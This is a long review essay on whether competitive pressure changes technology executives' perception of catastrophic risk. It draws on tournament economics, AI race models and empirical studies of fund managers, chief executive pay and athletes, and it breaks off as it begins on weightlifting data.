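# Does Sustained Competitive Pressure Change How Technology Executives Perceive Catastrophic Risk?

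## What it would mean for competition to change how an executive sees risk

Technology executives often have to choose between speed and caution. An aircraft maker can deliver a new model this year or spend another year testing it, and an AI company can release a system now or keep testing it. Economists, psychologists and management scholars have studied such choices for decades, mostly in settings where the worst outcome was a failed product or a bankrupt firm. The stakes are higher when the danger is catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of a rare, very large and largely irreversible harm that falls mostly on people outside the firm. The heads of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face this kind of choice, and several have said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe.

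Competitive pressure is the loss that a person or firm expects from falling behind a rival. Such pressure could make an executive act more dangerously without making the executive see less danger. An executive who launches a hazardous product early may have come to think it is safe. In that case, the executive's perceived risk, meaning the probability and severity of harm they believe in, has fallen. But the executive may instead think the product is just as hazardous as before, and launch it because losing the market looks worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives an example involving governments. Officials in a future AI race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of the technology if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Those officials would still see the danger. Even their risk tolerance, meaning how much perceived risk they accept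 for a given reward, could be unchanged, because the reward has grown.

### Four routes to a dangerous choice

The simplest way for competitive pressure to create danger is through rewards. In a tournament, where reward depends on rank rather than absolute performance, finishing second by even a week may be worth very little, so a small gain in speed can justify accepting a lot of danger.

Competitive pressure may also lower perceived risk. This could happen through overconfidence, where people overrate their own performance, their standing against others, or the precision of their beliefs. It could also happen through motivated belief, where someone believes something partly because it is pleasant or useful to believe. For example, believing that a product is safe is useful to anyone who has to ship it by a deadline.

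Competition may also shorten an executive's time horizon, which is how far ahead they consider consequences when making a decision. An executive who expects to lose the company within months may give little thought to a harm ten years away, even if they believe it will come. Finally, competition may affect who leads companies without changing anyone's mind about risk, if investors and boards favour people who saw little danger from the start. That would be a selection effect.

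These routes are hard to tell apart from behavior alone. *Perceived Risk Attitudes* (Weber and Milliman, 1997) discusses racetrack gamblers, who bet more on longshots after repeated losses. Losing may make them fonder of risk, but the paper also raises the possibility that losing changes which horses look risky to them. A footnote mentions explanations in which individual gamblers stay the same and only the mix of people betting changes, as would happen if the cautious ones went home early.

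The difference affects which remedy will work. Weber and Milliman argue that if perception has changed, the remedy is information that makes it more realistic, but if the preference for risk has changed, the remedy has to work on people's emotional responses. Something similar holds for any counterweight, an institution that corrects or overrides a leader's judgement of risk. An independent safety assessment may help an executive who underrates the danger, but it will do little for one who already agrees with the assessment and launches because a rival is about to.

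Weber and Milliman's own two experiments favour the explanation that perceived risk changes, rather than attitude to risk. In one, commuters chose between trains with uncertain arrival times. Their preferences changed depending on whether the options involved gaining or losing commuting time, which would count as a change in attitude to risk in a standard analysis. But their judgements of which train was riskier also changed, and most of them consistently liked or disliked the options they saw as riskier. In the other experiment, people made one series of investment decisions in which they earned money and another in which they lost it. They judged the risk of the same stocks differently in the two series, and again most kept a constant attitude to the risk they perceived. This is evidence about beliefs as well as behaviour, and it makes it plausible that rivalry could change perception too.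 Still, the experiments manipulated gains and losses, not competition, and neither involved catastrophic risk.

Evidence on selection is harder to interpret. Weber and Milliman cite a 1988 study by Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, which found that entrepreneurs were more optimistic about the risks than other managers but did not like risk more. Optimists may be more likely to found companies, or founding a company may make people optimistic, and comparing the two groups cannot show which. *Characteristics of Risk Taking Executives* (MacCrimmon and Wehrung, 1990), which applied 13 measures of risk taking to more than 500 top-level executives, has the same problem. If the successful ones take more risks, boldness may have helped them rise, or success may have made them bolder. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to follow the same people as the pressure on them changed.

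### A rule for launching early

One decision rule helps to keep the routes apart. An executive launches early if

added chance of winning × prize > added chance of disaster × loss the executive counts.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000, in whatever unit the executive cares about. Launching early adds 20 percentage points to the chance of winning and 3 points to the chance of disaster. The expected gain is 0.20 × 100 = 20 and the expected loss is 0.03 × 1,000 = 30, so the executive waits.

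If a rival closes in and launching early now adds 40 points to the chance of winning, the comparison becomes 40 against 30, and the executive launches with the same beliefs about the danger as before. If the competition stays the same but the executive comes to believe that the added danger is 1.5 points, the comparison becomes 20 against 15, and the executive again launches. The other routes also lead to a launch.

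| What changes | Expected gain | Expected loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 30 | Wait |
| Early launch adds 40 points of winning chance | 40 | 30 | Launch |
| The executive believes in 1.5 points of added danger | 20 | 15 | Launch |
| The executive gives a distant loss half its weight | 20 | 15 | Launch |
| A new executive takes over who always believed in 1.5 points | 20 | 15 | Launch |

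Several small changes can also combine to change the decision. Suppose rivalry raises the gain in the chance of winning from 20 points to 24, the executive's estimate of the danger falls from 3 points to 2.5, and the executive discounts the loss by a tenth, from 10 times the value of winning to 9. Any one of these changes alone would leave the executive waiting. Together they put the expected gain at 24 and the expected loss at 22.5, so the executive ships the product. That executive could honestly deny that competition had much affected their view of the risk.

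Two terms in the rule need care. One is the loss the executive *counts*. A disaster that costs the executive 1,000 may cost everyone together 20,000, and an executive who leaves the difference out has made no error about how dangerous the product is. The other is the *added* chance of disaster. If a rival will release an equally dangerous product next month anyway, waiting may prevent little harm, so the added danger can be small while the total danger is large. An executive may therefore say that the technology is terrifying and that their own launch hardly matters, without contradiction. (Whether the rival really would have launched is another question, and one on which a competitor is not the best judge.)

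Hostility toward a rival can affect an executive's decision to launch in the same way as a larger prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a 2016 model of AI races by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, with a quantity called enmity that runs from 0 to 1. At an enmity of 0.4, a firm regards another firm's victory as 40 percent as bad as disaster. The prize of 100 and loss of 1,000 in the example correspond to an enmity of roughly 0.1, and the executive would launch once enmity passed about 0.15.

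Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, derives a similar rule for AI companies in a formal model. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, and each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Gan asks how large a reduction in hazard would persuade a company to accept one more month of delay. The required reduction is larger because a later payoff is worth less, each company bears only part of the hazard its own speed adds, and delay worsens its odds of winning the prize. In the illustrative calibration, three racing companies get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interest would extend the period to 69 months and cut the probability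 to about 4 percent. Such a rule is an extreme case of pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up.

The companies in the model face the same known hazard whether they race or coordinate, but they have reason to count different consequences in each case. Competition could therefore, in principle, produce an enormous difference in danger without changing anyone's beliefs. The specific numbers deserve less trust, because Gan took the 75 percent from a published scenario and fitted the strength of the contest so that racing companies would put half their computing power into research. The contest therefore accounts for whatever the other two forces do not. And since the model holds beliefs about the hazard fixed, it is not evidence that they stay fixed in real companies.

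Experiments can at least let participants' beliefs vary. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people raced under fixed rules while the experimenters varied the private risk of unsafe moves. Unsafe choices followed the state of the race more closely than the level of risk or the participants' general attitudes to risk. Interim rank, a contestant's position before the contest is over, evidently mattered. But this finding is about behaviour, and a participant who took an unsafe step after falling behind may have thought the step was less risky or may have just needed it more.

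### How managers describe risk

Executives mostly don't multiply probabilities by losses, as the rule does. March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, compared the theory of rational choice with studies of how managers think. In that theory, as in much of finance, risk is the spread of possible outcomes, including good ones, but managers tend to use the word for the size of what they could lose. March and Shapira concluded that managers are quite insensitive to estimates of probability and that their decisions depend heavily on which performance targets hold their attention. They also found that managers distinguish sharply between gambling, which means accepting the odds, and taking risks, which they see as working to improve the odds.

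Shapira's later survey of 700 managers, reported in *Risk Taking* (1995), similarly found that they build scenarios instead of estimating probabilities and are strongly influenced by the need to keep control. The rule is therefore best treated as a way for an observer to sort the possible causes of a decision, not as a description of how the executive reached it.

The belief in control matters most for catastrophic risk because it can change while every stated probability stays the same. Suppose an executive thinks there is a 6 percent chance that a new system has a disastrous fault, and a 50 percent chance that the company's engineers would catch it in time. The chance of a disastrous fault going uncaught is then 3 percent. Competition intensifies, the team performs well for a few months, and the executive comes to think that the engineers would catch three faults in four. The chance is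 now 1.5 percent, which is low enough for a launch in the example above. A researcher who asked how likely such systems are to have a disastrous fault would hear 6 percent both times and record no change in belief.

Such confidence may be justified. Engineers do catch faults, and managers who treat risk as something to work on often reduce it. But belief in control can become a problem when it grows faster than the evidence for it. The psychologist Ellen Langer defined the "illusion of control" as expecting a higher chance of personal success than the objective odds warrant. *Double Whammy* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013), a study of overruns in 1,471 computing projects, connects that illusion with March and Shapira's managers, who ignored rare events and concentrated on short-term rewards whose known risks seemed controllable. After a success, the same managers emphasized how risky the venture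 had been and played down luck. On this account, an executive would draw the wrong lesson about rare disasters from a run of successes, since most runs without a disaster owe something to chance.

Budzier and Flyvbjerg also report evidence on the other side. In experiments from 1980, 44 percent of managers turned cautious once the researchers introduced potentially ruinous losses. Managers, then, do not simply ignore extreme outcomes, but it is less clear whose ruin they have in mind. The same paper describes a 1999 study by Meszaros of how six chemical firms reassessed their risks after the 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal. Meszaros reconstructed the sequence of questions the firms asked about a rare event, and the first was whether it threatened the company's survival. For a company in a race, losing may also threaten survival, and may do so sooner than a catastrophe would.

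### What counts as evidence of belief

An executive's decision to launch a product can be consistent with several beliefs about its risk, so showing that competition has changed how the executive sees risk requires evidence about the beliefs themselves. The available kinds of evidence differ mainly in how much someone would lose by reporting a belief they do not hold.

Public statements are the weakest evidence of how an executive sees risk. An executive speaks to investors, regulators, recruits and rivals at once, and may play danger down to reassure some of them or play it up to look responsible. Such texts can still be informative. Miązek and Światowiec-Szczepańska (2026), in *Promote or prevent?*, used a word-counting dictionary on shareholder letters from 82 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, and found that firms took more strategic risk where the chief executive's letters leaned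 toward pursuing gains over avoiding losses. But this measures the chief executive's motives, not how much danger they perceived, and the wording may be that of whoever drafted the letter.

Surveys do better, particularly anonymous ones, because respondents have less reason to worry about how their answers will look. But a survey can measure something other than perceived risk. In *On the perception and operationalization of risk perception*, Ganzach, Ellis and colleagues (2008) argued that one measure of perceived risk, made up of several questions, really captures how attractive an option looks. They prefer to ask plainly, "How risky is the situation?" The flaw would be serious in studies of competition, because rivalry makes an early launch more attractive and the measure could record that added appeal as a fall in perceived risk.

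Private documents such as emails and board minutes are better evidence, since people write them to get work done. But executives who expect lawsuits write carefully, and a memo arguing for a launch date is meant to persuade, even if few people read it. Courts and leakers also release only some of the documents. If those documents express no worry about safety, perhaps nobody worried, or perhaps those who did discussed it by phone.

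Paid belief questions reward accuracy with money. Under a common scheme, the payment shrinks with the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it does not), so people do best on average by stating what they believe. This incentive is weak for rare events. With $10,000 at stake, someone who believes the chance is 3 percent but reports 1.5 percent loses an average of $2.25 (0.015² × $10,000), far too little to outweigh a chief executive's interest in sounding calm. If the event is a catastrophe, there may also be nobody left to pay or collect after it happens.

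How executives invest their own money is the strongest evidence of how they see ordinary financial risks, because feigning confidence costs them money. One example is the homes that finance managers bought for themselves before a housing crash. But these choices can also reflect taxes, restrictions on selling, or a need for cash. They are much weaker evidence of how executives see the largest catastrophes. A founder who keeps everything in the company's shares may be sure that its products are safe, or may think disaster quite likely but expect that it would make every other investment worthless too.

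## How a prize for rank makes danger worth accepting

When a vice-president becomes president of a company, their salary may triple in a day without a matching increase in skill. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, explained the raise as a prize. In their account, much of the effect of a president's pay is to give everyone below a reason to compete for the job.

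Their model has two contestants. Each one's output is effort plus luck, and whoever produces more receives a prize W₁ while the other receives a smaller prize W₂, whatever the margin. Effort gets more costly as it increases, so each contestant works up to the point where

cost of one more unit of effort = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0).

Here g(0) is how much one more unit of effort adds to the chance of winning when both contestants make the same effort. Only the gap between the prizes affects effort. Raising both prizes by the same amount makes the contest more attractive to enter, but gives neither contestant a reason to work harder. Since both contestants face the same problem, they make the same effort, and who wins depends only on luck.

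In Lazear and Rosen's model, contestants cannot choose how much luck affects the result. Lazear and Rosen add in a footnote that risk-averse workers who could choose would tend to be too cautious. But later economists who gave contestants this choice found that the contestants had strong reasons to gamble.

### Choosing a wider spread

Many real contestants can choose how much risk to take. *Risk Taking in Selection Contests* (Hvide and Kristiansen, 2000) gives the example of an employee who can work thoroughly or hastily. Similarly, a company can test a product for a long or short time before releasing it, and a short test may lead to a big success or a recall.

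Suppose one contestant is a unit behind the other, and the difference between their luck follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The trailing contestant wins only if their luck is better by more than one unit, which happens about 16 percent of the time. If the standard deviation is 2, the deficit is only half a standard deviation, and the trailing contestant wins about 31 percent of the time. At 4, the figure is 40 percent. The wider spread doesn't improve the trailing contestant's average result, and it makes terrible results more likely, but losing by ten units is no worse for them than losing by one.

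The same rise in the standard deviation, from 1 to 2, lowers the leader's chance of winning from 84 to 69 percent, so a leader prefers predictable results. But the leader can do little about it, because the trailing contestant can produce the whole change alone. If both contestants' luck varied equally at the start, the trailing one does this by raising the standard deviation of their own luck from about 0.7 to 1.9. Even if the leader then removed all luck from their own result, the trailing contestant would still win about 30 percent of the time.

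Both contestants know the odds exactly, and neither likes danger for its own sake. In the launch rule, with a prize of 100 and a disaster loss of 1,000, the extra 15 percentage points of winning chance are worth 15. The trailing contestant would accept up to 1.5 percentage points of added disaster risk to get them, while the leader would accept none. The experiment in which people made unsafe moves after falling behind in an AI race fits this pattern.

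If contestants can widen the spread of their results without penalty or limit, the weaker ones keep widening it until talent stops mattering and each of n contestants has a one-in-n chance of winning. Hvide and Kristiansen called results like this "annoying" and built a more restricted model, in which weak and strong contestants choose between a safe and a risky approach. If both play safe, a strong contestant always beats a weak one. The risky approach leads to either the best possible result or the worst.

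In that model, tougher opposition can also lead weak contestants to gamble. Suppose two contestants are drawn at random from a pool, and a weak contestant's gamble succeeds one time in five. If 58 percent of the pool is strong, a weak contestant who plays safe can win only against another weak one, and then only half the time, so the chance of winning is 21 percent. Gambling would give 20 percent, so everyone plays safe. If 62 percent of the pool is strong, playing safe gives a weak contestant only a 19 percent chance, so the weak contestants start to gamble. The chance that the winner is strong then falls from 82 to 76 percent, even though the pool has improved. Hvide and Kristiansen prove that adding a third contestant can have the same effect.

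Evenly matched contestants may also prefer more risk because it lets them work less. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) models contestants who choose both how hard to work and how much risk to take. Suppose the winner gets 5, the loser gets nothing, and effort costs half its square. If the difference in the contestants' luck has a standard deviation of 1, each puts in 2 units of effort at a cost of 2, wins 2.5 on average, and nets 0.5. If the standard deviation is 2, extra effort raises the chance of winning by only half as much, so each puts in 1 unit at a cost of 0.5, still wins 2.5 on average, and nets 2. Hvide found that the contest has only one equilibrium (a set of choices that no contestant can improve on alone), in which risk is excessive and effort is low. Giving the top prize to the most moderate output instead can restore low risk and high effort.

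Kräkel distinguishes this effort effect from a likelihood effect, the change in the odds of winning. He shows that the two are strictly interrelated when contestants put in unequal effort. The likelihood effect seems more relevant to a company that is behind in a technology race, because such a company has more reason to fear losing than to want to reduce its effort.

### A disaster that harms every racer

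So far, the worst result of a failed gamble has been losing the contest, but a catastrophe would harm the winner, the losers and people who never entered. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2013) presents an early version of their AI race model, in which greater safety means less speed. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins the race. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

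Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, where e is enmity, the degree to which a rival's success feels like a disaster. But the team has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the cost balance when

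s = μ / (e × n).

With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety. A larger μ also reduces the danger, because skill then matters more than shortcuts on safety.

In the full-enmity example, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team learns its own capability, or if all of them learn everyone's. When capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to cut its precautions until the runner-up would gain nothing by taking even fewer. It has to cut more when the runner-up is closer in capability. In the contest over luck, the leader did not want to gamble. Here, skipping precautions makes a team faster, which also helps a leader with a close rival.

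*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) begins with the Manhattan Project, whose physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run any chance of ending humanity. He later settled on a maximum acceptable chance of about three in a million, and the project continued after the calculated chance came out slightly lower. Polborn calls that precision "pure fantasy" because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model.

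In Polborn's own model, each competitor decides how loosely to restrain a technology. Looser restraints make the technology stronger, but past a threshold that no one knows, it destroys all the competitors. Only the loosest competitor's choice affects whether that happens, so a stricter competitor can loosen its restraints to match and improve its odds of winning without adding any danger. All of them therefore end up equally loose, at a level that depends only on the competitor who values winning most. If that competitor comes to value winning more, the others become more reckless too, even though their values and beliefs haven't changed.

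Polborn works out an example in which the danger rises in proportion to looseness. In the safest equilibrium,

chance of catastrophe = 1 / [1 + (N² / (N − 1)) × (1 + v/N) / (αv)].

N is the number of competitors, v is the value of winning relative to the loss from catastrophe, and α measures how decisive an advantage is. A competitor 10 percent looser than its only rival wins 57 percent of the time when α is 3, and 95 percent when α is 30. If two competitors each consider the catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good (v = 0.1), the chance of catastrophe is about 7 percent when α is 3 and 42 percent when α is 30. These are the best cases. Total recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because if one competitor has dropped every restraint, the other gains nothing by keeping any.

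### Whether more rivals mean more danger

The two models predict different effects from adding competitors. The table shows the chance of disaster in each. The first model uses μ = 1, full enmity and no information about capabilities, and the second uses v = 0.1.

| Competitors | Armstrong and colleagues | Polborn, α = 3 | Polborn, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 80% | 4.5% | 32% |
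| 10 | 90% | 2.6% | 21% |

The difference comes from who can cause the disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's AI can do so, so a team's own carelessness can hurt it only if it wins. In a field of ten, a team is unlikely to win, so it has less reason to be careful. In Polborn's model, the least careful competitor endangers everyone, itself included, whether or not it wins. Its own loss from a catastrophe is about the same however many rivals it has, but being slightly less careful is less likely to decide a contest among ten than a contest between two. Competition is still the source of the danger, since a single developer would be more careful than two rivals.

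Even in the first model, adding teams can make disaster less likely, despite the extra pressure, when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Teams with only that knowledge take risks when they are weak, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 4, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five.

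Polborn later helped build a model with the opposite result from the 2025 one. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level. In the model, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and each firm divides its share between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more firms shifts resources toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

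More competition therefore makes this race more dangerous. Giving each firm more to spend always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of catastrophe depends on market size. The effect reverses at the critical size where a firm's expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that the right policy may be to limit the number of competitors and then support them, so that they have room for both safety and new capabilities. In the model, a firm also has a reason to commit publicly to going slower if others find the commitment credible, because its rivals should respond by slowing down too.

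Competition can either hasten or delay deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that an advantage to moving first can lead companies to deploy AI prematurely, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But a company may also hold back and learn from its rivals' experiments without taking the risk itself. The number of competitors is therefore a poor measure of competitive pressure, because the value of a small lead and whether a company avoids harm by staying out matter at least as much.

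### How a shared loss cancels out

In each of these races, competitors still weigh the harm they would suffer in a disaster. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a case in which the size of that harm has no effect on the decision at all. Two players are close to deploying AGI, and each must choose whether to go first or let the other do so. AGI is worth V, deploying it costs I, and the runner-up receives a share S of the value. With probability p the system is disastrous, and each player loses D. The expected payoffs are

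launching first: (1 − S)(1 − p)V − pD − I

waiting: S(1 − p)V − pD.

The term pD appears in both lines, because the player who waits suffers the same disaster. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

(1 − 2S)(1 − p)V − I,

which does not contain D. A player therefore launches whenever V exceeds I / [(1 − 2S)(1 − p)], whether the disaster would be a recession or human extinction.

Launching is worthwhile in its own right only if the first line is above zero, which requires V to exceed (I + pD) / [(1 − S)(1 − p)]. Suppose that I is 9, p is 10 percent, D is 1,000 and the runner-up gets nothing. Players launch once AGI is worth more than 10, but the launch has a positive expected value only above 121. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If AGI is worth 50, launching has an expected payoff of −64 and waiting has one of −100, so a player who has made no mistake launches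 and expects to be worse off than if nobody had built the technology. Doubling D to 2,000 leaves the lower threshold at 10 and moves the upper one to 232. A worse catastrophe thus widens the region without delaying anyone. (Tan's proposition about this subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, but the result holds.)

The probability of disaster still matters a little, because a player whose system causes a disaster wins no prize. If both players believe that p is 50 percent rather than 10 percent, the launch threshold rises from 10 to 18, but a player who thinks AGI is worth 50 would still launch.

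Tan contrasts this race with a nuclear standoff, where holding back keeps the peace. Only a first strike brings on the loss, so a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive. The cancellation in the AI race holds only if waiting is useless. If one player waits, the other must deploy at the same moment with an equally dangerous system, and the disaster must harm the waiting player exactly as much as if they had launched. Tan also assumes that both players are risk-neutral and alike.

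The least secure of these assumptions is that the rival is certain to launch. Suppose a player who waits expects a 50% chance that the rival will wait too, and values that outcome at zero. With the other numbers unchanged, the player now launches only if AGI is worth more than about 66, and if D doubles, the threshold rises to 121. The size of the catastrophe matters again once restraint has some chance of preventing it. Tan defends the assumption on the grounds that the model concerns a race already under way, where the rival accelerates by default. A 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, covers the choice before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first.

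*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes the payoffs, arguing that the benefits of racing may be smaller than its advocates think and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. It criticises the view that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If the paper is right, a player who races because it assumes its rival will launch anyway may be making that launch more likely.

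A difference in safety between the players also makes D, the size of the disaster, matter again, but here a larger D can favor launching. If a player believes its own system has an 8 percent chance of disaster and the rival's has a 10 percent chance, going first appears to reduce the chance of disaster by 2 percentage points. With D at 1,000, that reduction is worth 20, which is more than the cost of deploying, so the player would launch even if AGI had no value. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". Because it grows with the size of the disaster, the player most afraid of catastrophe may be the most eager to go first. If both players believe they are the safer one, both have a reason to hurry, even though at least one of them is wrong.

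The algebra also suggests two ways to slow the race. The first is a penalty that falls only on the player who launches an unsafe system, which does not cancel because it appears in only one of the two lines. To make players as cautious as their joint interest requires, the penalty would have to equal 2D, twice each player's loss from a global disaster, and Tan concedes that nobody could post that much collateral. The second is to share the prize, which reduces the gain from winning. In the example with D at 1,000, the runner-up would need to receive about 48 percent of AGI's value, leaving almost no advantage to finishing first.

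### Reckless choices with accurate beliefs

Dziuda uses similar reasoning to explain why some leaders of AI companies warn publicly about catastrophe while investing billions in the technology. In that model, firms keep racing when the market exceeds the critical size, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy that a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate" and hope to win. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such firms may sincerely want regulation, because a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure to sacrifice safety.

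This explanation is coherent, but like Gan's model, it assumes that executives' beliefs are accurate and so cannot show that they are. In Tan's example, where AGI is worth 50, players launch whether they all believe the chance of disaster is 10 percent or 1 percent. Years of competition could therefore have moved their estimates from one figure to the other without changing the decision.

Mistaken beliefs can also make competitors more cautious. Many people who compete for rank overrate themselves. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) cites studies that found overconfidence among chief executives, fund managers, and poker and chess players. In the contest over luck, a contestant who is one unit behind but believes they are one unit ahead would choose the safer, narrow spread, which would lower their chance of winning by 15 percentage points.

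## Risk-taking by executives, athletes and pilots in competition

Tournament theory predicts that contestants take more risks when they are behind and fewer when they are ahead. Economists and management scholars have tested this in settings where ranks are public and results are easy to count, such as mutual funds, weightlifting, motor racing and aerial combat. Most of these studies are about position, meaning how far a contestant is from the lead or from being overtaken. Studies of executive pay are mainly about the size of the prize. Those of American football and fighter pilots are about rivalry, a history between particular competitors that makes losing to each other worse than losing to a stranger.

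All of this research observes what people did, and none of it measures how dangerous they thought it was.

### Funds and companies that are behind

Investors send much of their new money to the mutual funds at the top of the annual rankings, and managers earn fees on the money they manage. A manager who is behind at mid-year therefore has more to gain than to lose by taking risks. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, tested whether managers acted on this incentive, using 334 growth-oriented funds between 1976 and 1991. Funds that were losing at mid-year then raised their volatility (how widely their returns swing) more than funds that were winning. An article in the management magazine strategy+business about a test of this kind reported that the pattern held over 12 years and was much stronger in the last few.

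Comparing winners and losers in the same year rules out anything that affected every fund equally, such as a market crash, but the two groups may own different assets. If a fund lost money in the spring because it held small technology companies, and their shares then became more volatile, the fund's volatility would rise without any decision by its manager.

Company boards create a similar contest when they tie a chief executive's pay to the company's performance against a list of peers. *Rocking the boat* (Do, Zhang and Zuo, 2022) found that firms trailing their peers partway through the evaluation period took more risk in the rest of it than firms that were ahead. The difference was larger near the end of the period and when winning mattered more to the chief executive.

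The best reason to think that the contract causes the extra risk is that the gap in risk widens as the pay deadline approaches. Shares that have fallen tend to swing more because the company's debts are now larger relative to the value of its shares. This could make losing firms look riskier even if their chief executives did nothing, but it is less clear why it would widen the gap near a deadline. Boards also choose which chief executives get these contracts, so the results may not apply to firms whose boards prefer other kinds of pay.

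Executives can also lose their jobs for falling behind, and fear of this seems to reduce their risk-taking. In a study described in Harbert College of Business' *Firing a CEO affects behavior, job performance of competitors* (2020), chief executives cut back on strategic risks after a competitor's board fired its chief executive. The researchers attribute this to the chief executives' worry about their own jobs. Fund managers have mixed motives too. *Managerial Incentives in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Ma, Tang and Wang, 2024) lists both career concerns and the wish to attract investors' money.

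In the simplest tournament models, coming last is no worse than coming second. However, an executive whose board will forgive a mediocre year but not a disastrous one may become more cautious when behind. How competitive pressure affects an executive therefore depends partly on what happens to the losers.

### Larger prizes for chief executives

Senior managers compete to become their company's chief executive, and the pay gap between that job and the next layer down is a rough measure of the prize. In *Tournament incentives, firm risk, and corporate policies*, Kini and Williams (2011) found that companies with larger gaps were riskier. These companies spent more on research and development, concentrated on fewer lines of business and borrowed more, but invested less in physical assets. When Kini and Williams tested financial firms separately, they again found more risk where the gap was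 larger.

This evidence is weak because the same board sets the pay and approves the strategy. A board that wants bold growth may both offer a big prize and back risky projects, so the prize may not have caused the projects.

Coles, Li and Wang (2018), in *Industry Tournament Incentives*, partly avoided this problem by studying a prize that a company's board does not control. They measured the gap between a chief executive's pay and that of the second-highest-paid chief executive in the same industry. They did not use the highest pay because a one-off payment could distort that figure. In their data, covering more than 2,200 American companies from 1992 to 2005, the median gap was $14.3 million, while the median chief executive earned about $2 million.

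When the gap was one standard deviation larger, the variance of the company's daily share returns in the following year was 0.004 higher, a rise of about 13 percent relative to the mean of 0.030. (These figures are probably standard deviations, since a variance of 0.030 would mean typical daily swings of 17 percent, but the proportion is what matters here.) Companies with larger gaps also did more research, borrowed more and had higher market values relative to their assets, so the extra risk was not simply waste.

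To show that the gap causes the risk, Coles and colleagues needed measures that affect the gap but are not otherwise connected to the company's risk, and they used two. The first is the average pay of chief executives in other industries with headquarters within 250 kilometres, which tends to raise local pay and so narrow the gap. The second is the total pay of chief executives in the industry, excluding the two whose pay defines the gap. They also compared each chief executive with the same person at the same company in other years, so a lasting taste for risk cannot explain the result.

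Industry pay is the less convincing of the two quantities. When an industry booms, as internet companies did in the late 1990s, top pay and the riskiness of every firm may rise together. Coles and colleagues reduced this problem by controlling for the industry's volatility, but they still advised caution because they could not be sure that either quantity affects risk only through the pay gap.

However, the link between the gap and risk was stronger where chief executives moved between companies more easily and had a better chance of winning the prize, a pattern that a general boom would not obviously produce. Most companies hire their chief executives from within, but an executive can gain from the contest without moving if the board raises their pay to keep them. In an earlier survey that Coles and colleagues cite, over three-quarters of chief executives said that their job market prospects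 influenced their decisions more than their current pay scheme did.

In these studies, shareholders bear most of the risk, and they may have wanted it. *Industry Tournament Incentives and the U.S. Financial Systemic Risk* (Nguyen, Suardi and Zhao, 2025) is more relevant to catastrophe because it measures danger to outsiders. It covers American financial institutions from 1992 to 2021 and estimates how much the financial system's potential losses grow when one institution is in distress. When the pay gap was one standard deviation larger, this estimate was higher by 36 percent of its mean, or by 49 percent when only the most extreme losses were considered.

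Part of the increase came from institutions that were riskier on their own, but 30 to 50 percent came from institutions taking the same risks at the same time. Institutions with larger pay gaps relied more on non-interest income, kept thinner capital buffers and had share prices that moved more with the rest of the industry.

Some people competing for rank may take the same kinds of risk as their rivals but in larger amounts, since merely matching a rival would not help them overtake. A bank with twice its industry's exposure to the housing market beats the others in every good year, but in a bad year it fails while they are too weak to absorb the damage. Nguyen and colleagues report only associations, though, and the same factors may both widen pay gaps and make banks fragile.

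### What weightlifters announce

In most competitions, an observer sees only the result, and a terrible result can come from a big gamble or from bad luck with a small one. Weightlifters, however, must announce each weight before they attempt it, so Genakos and Pagliero (2012) could measure the gamble and the performance separately in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*. They used records of 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006.

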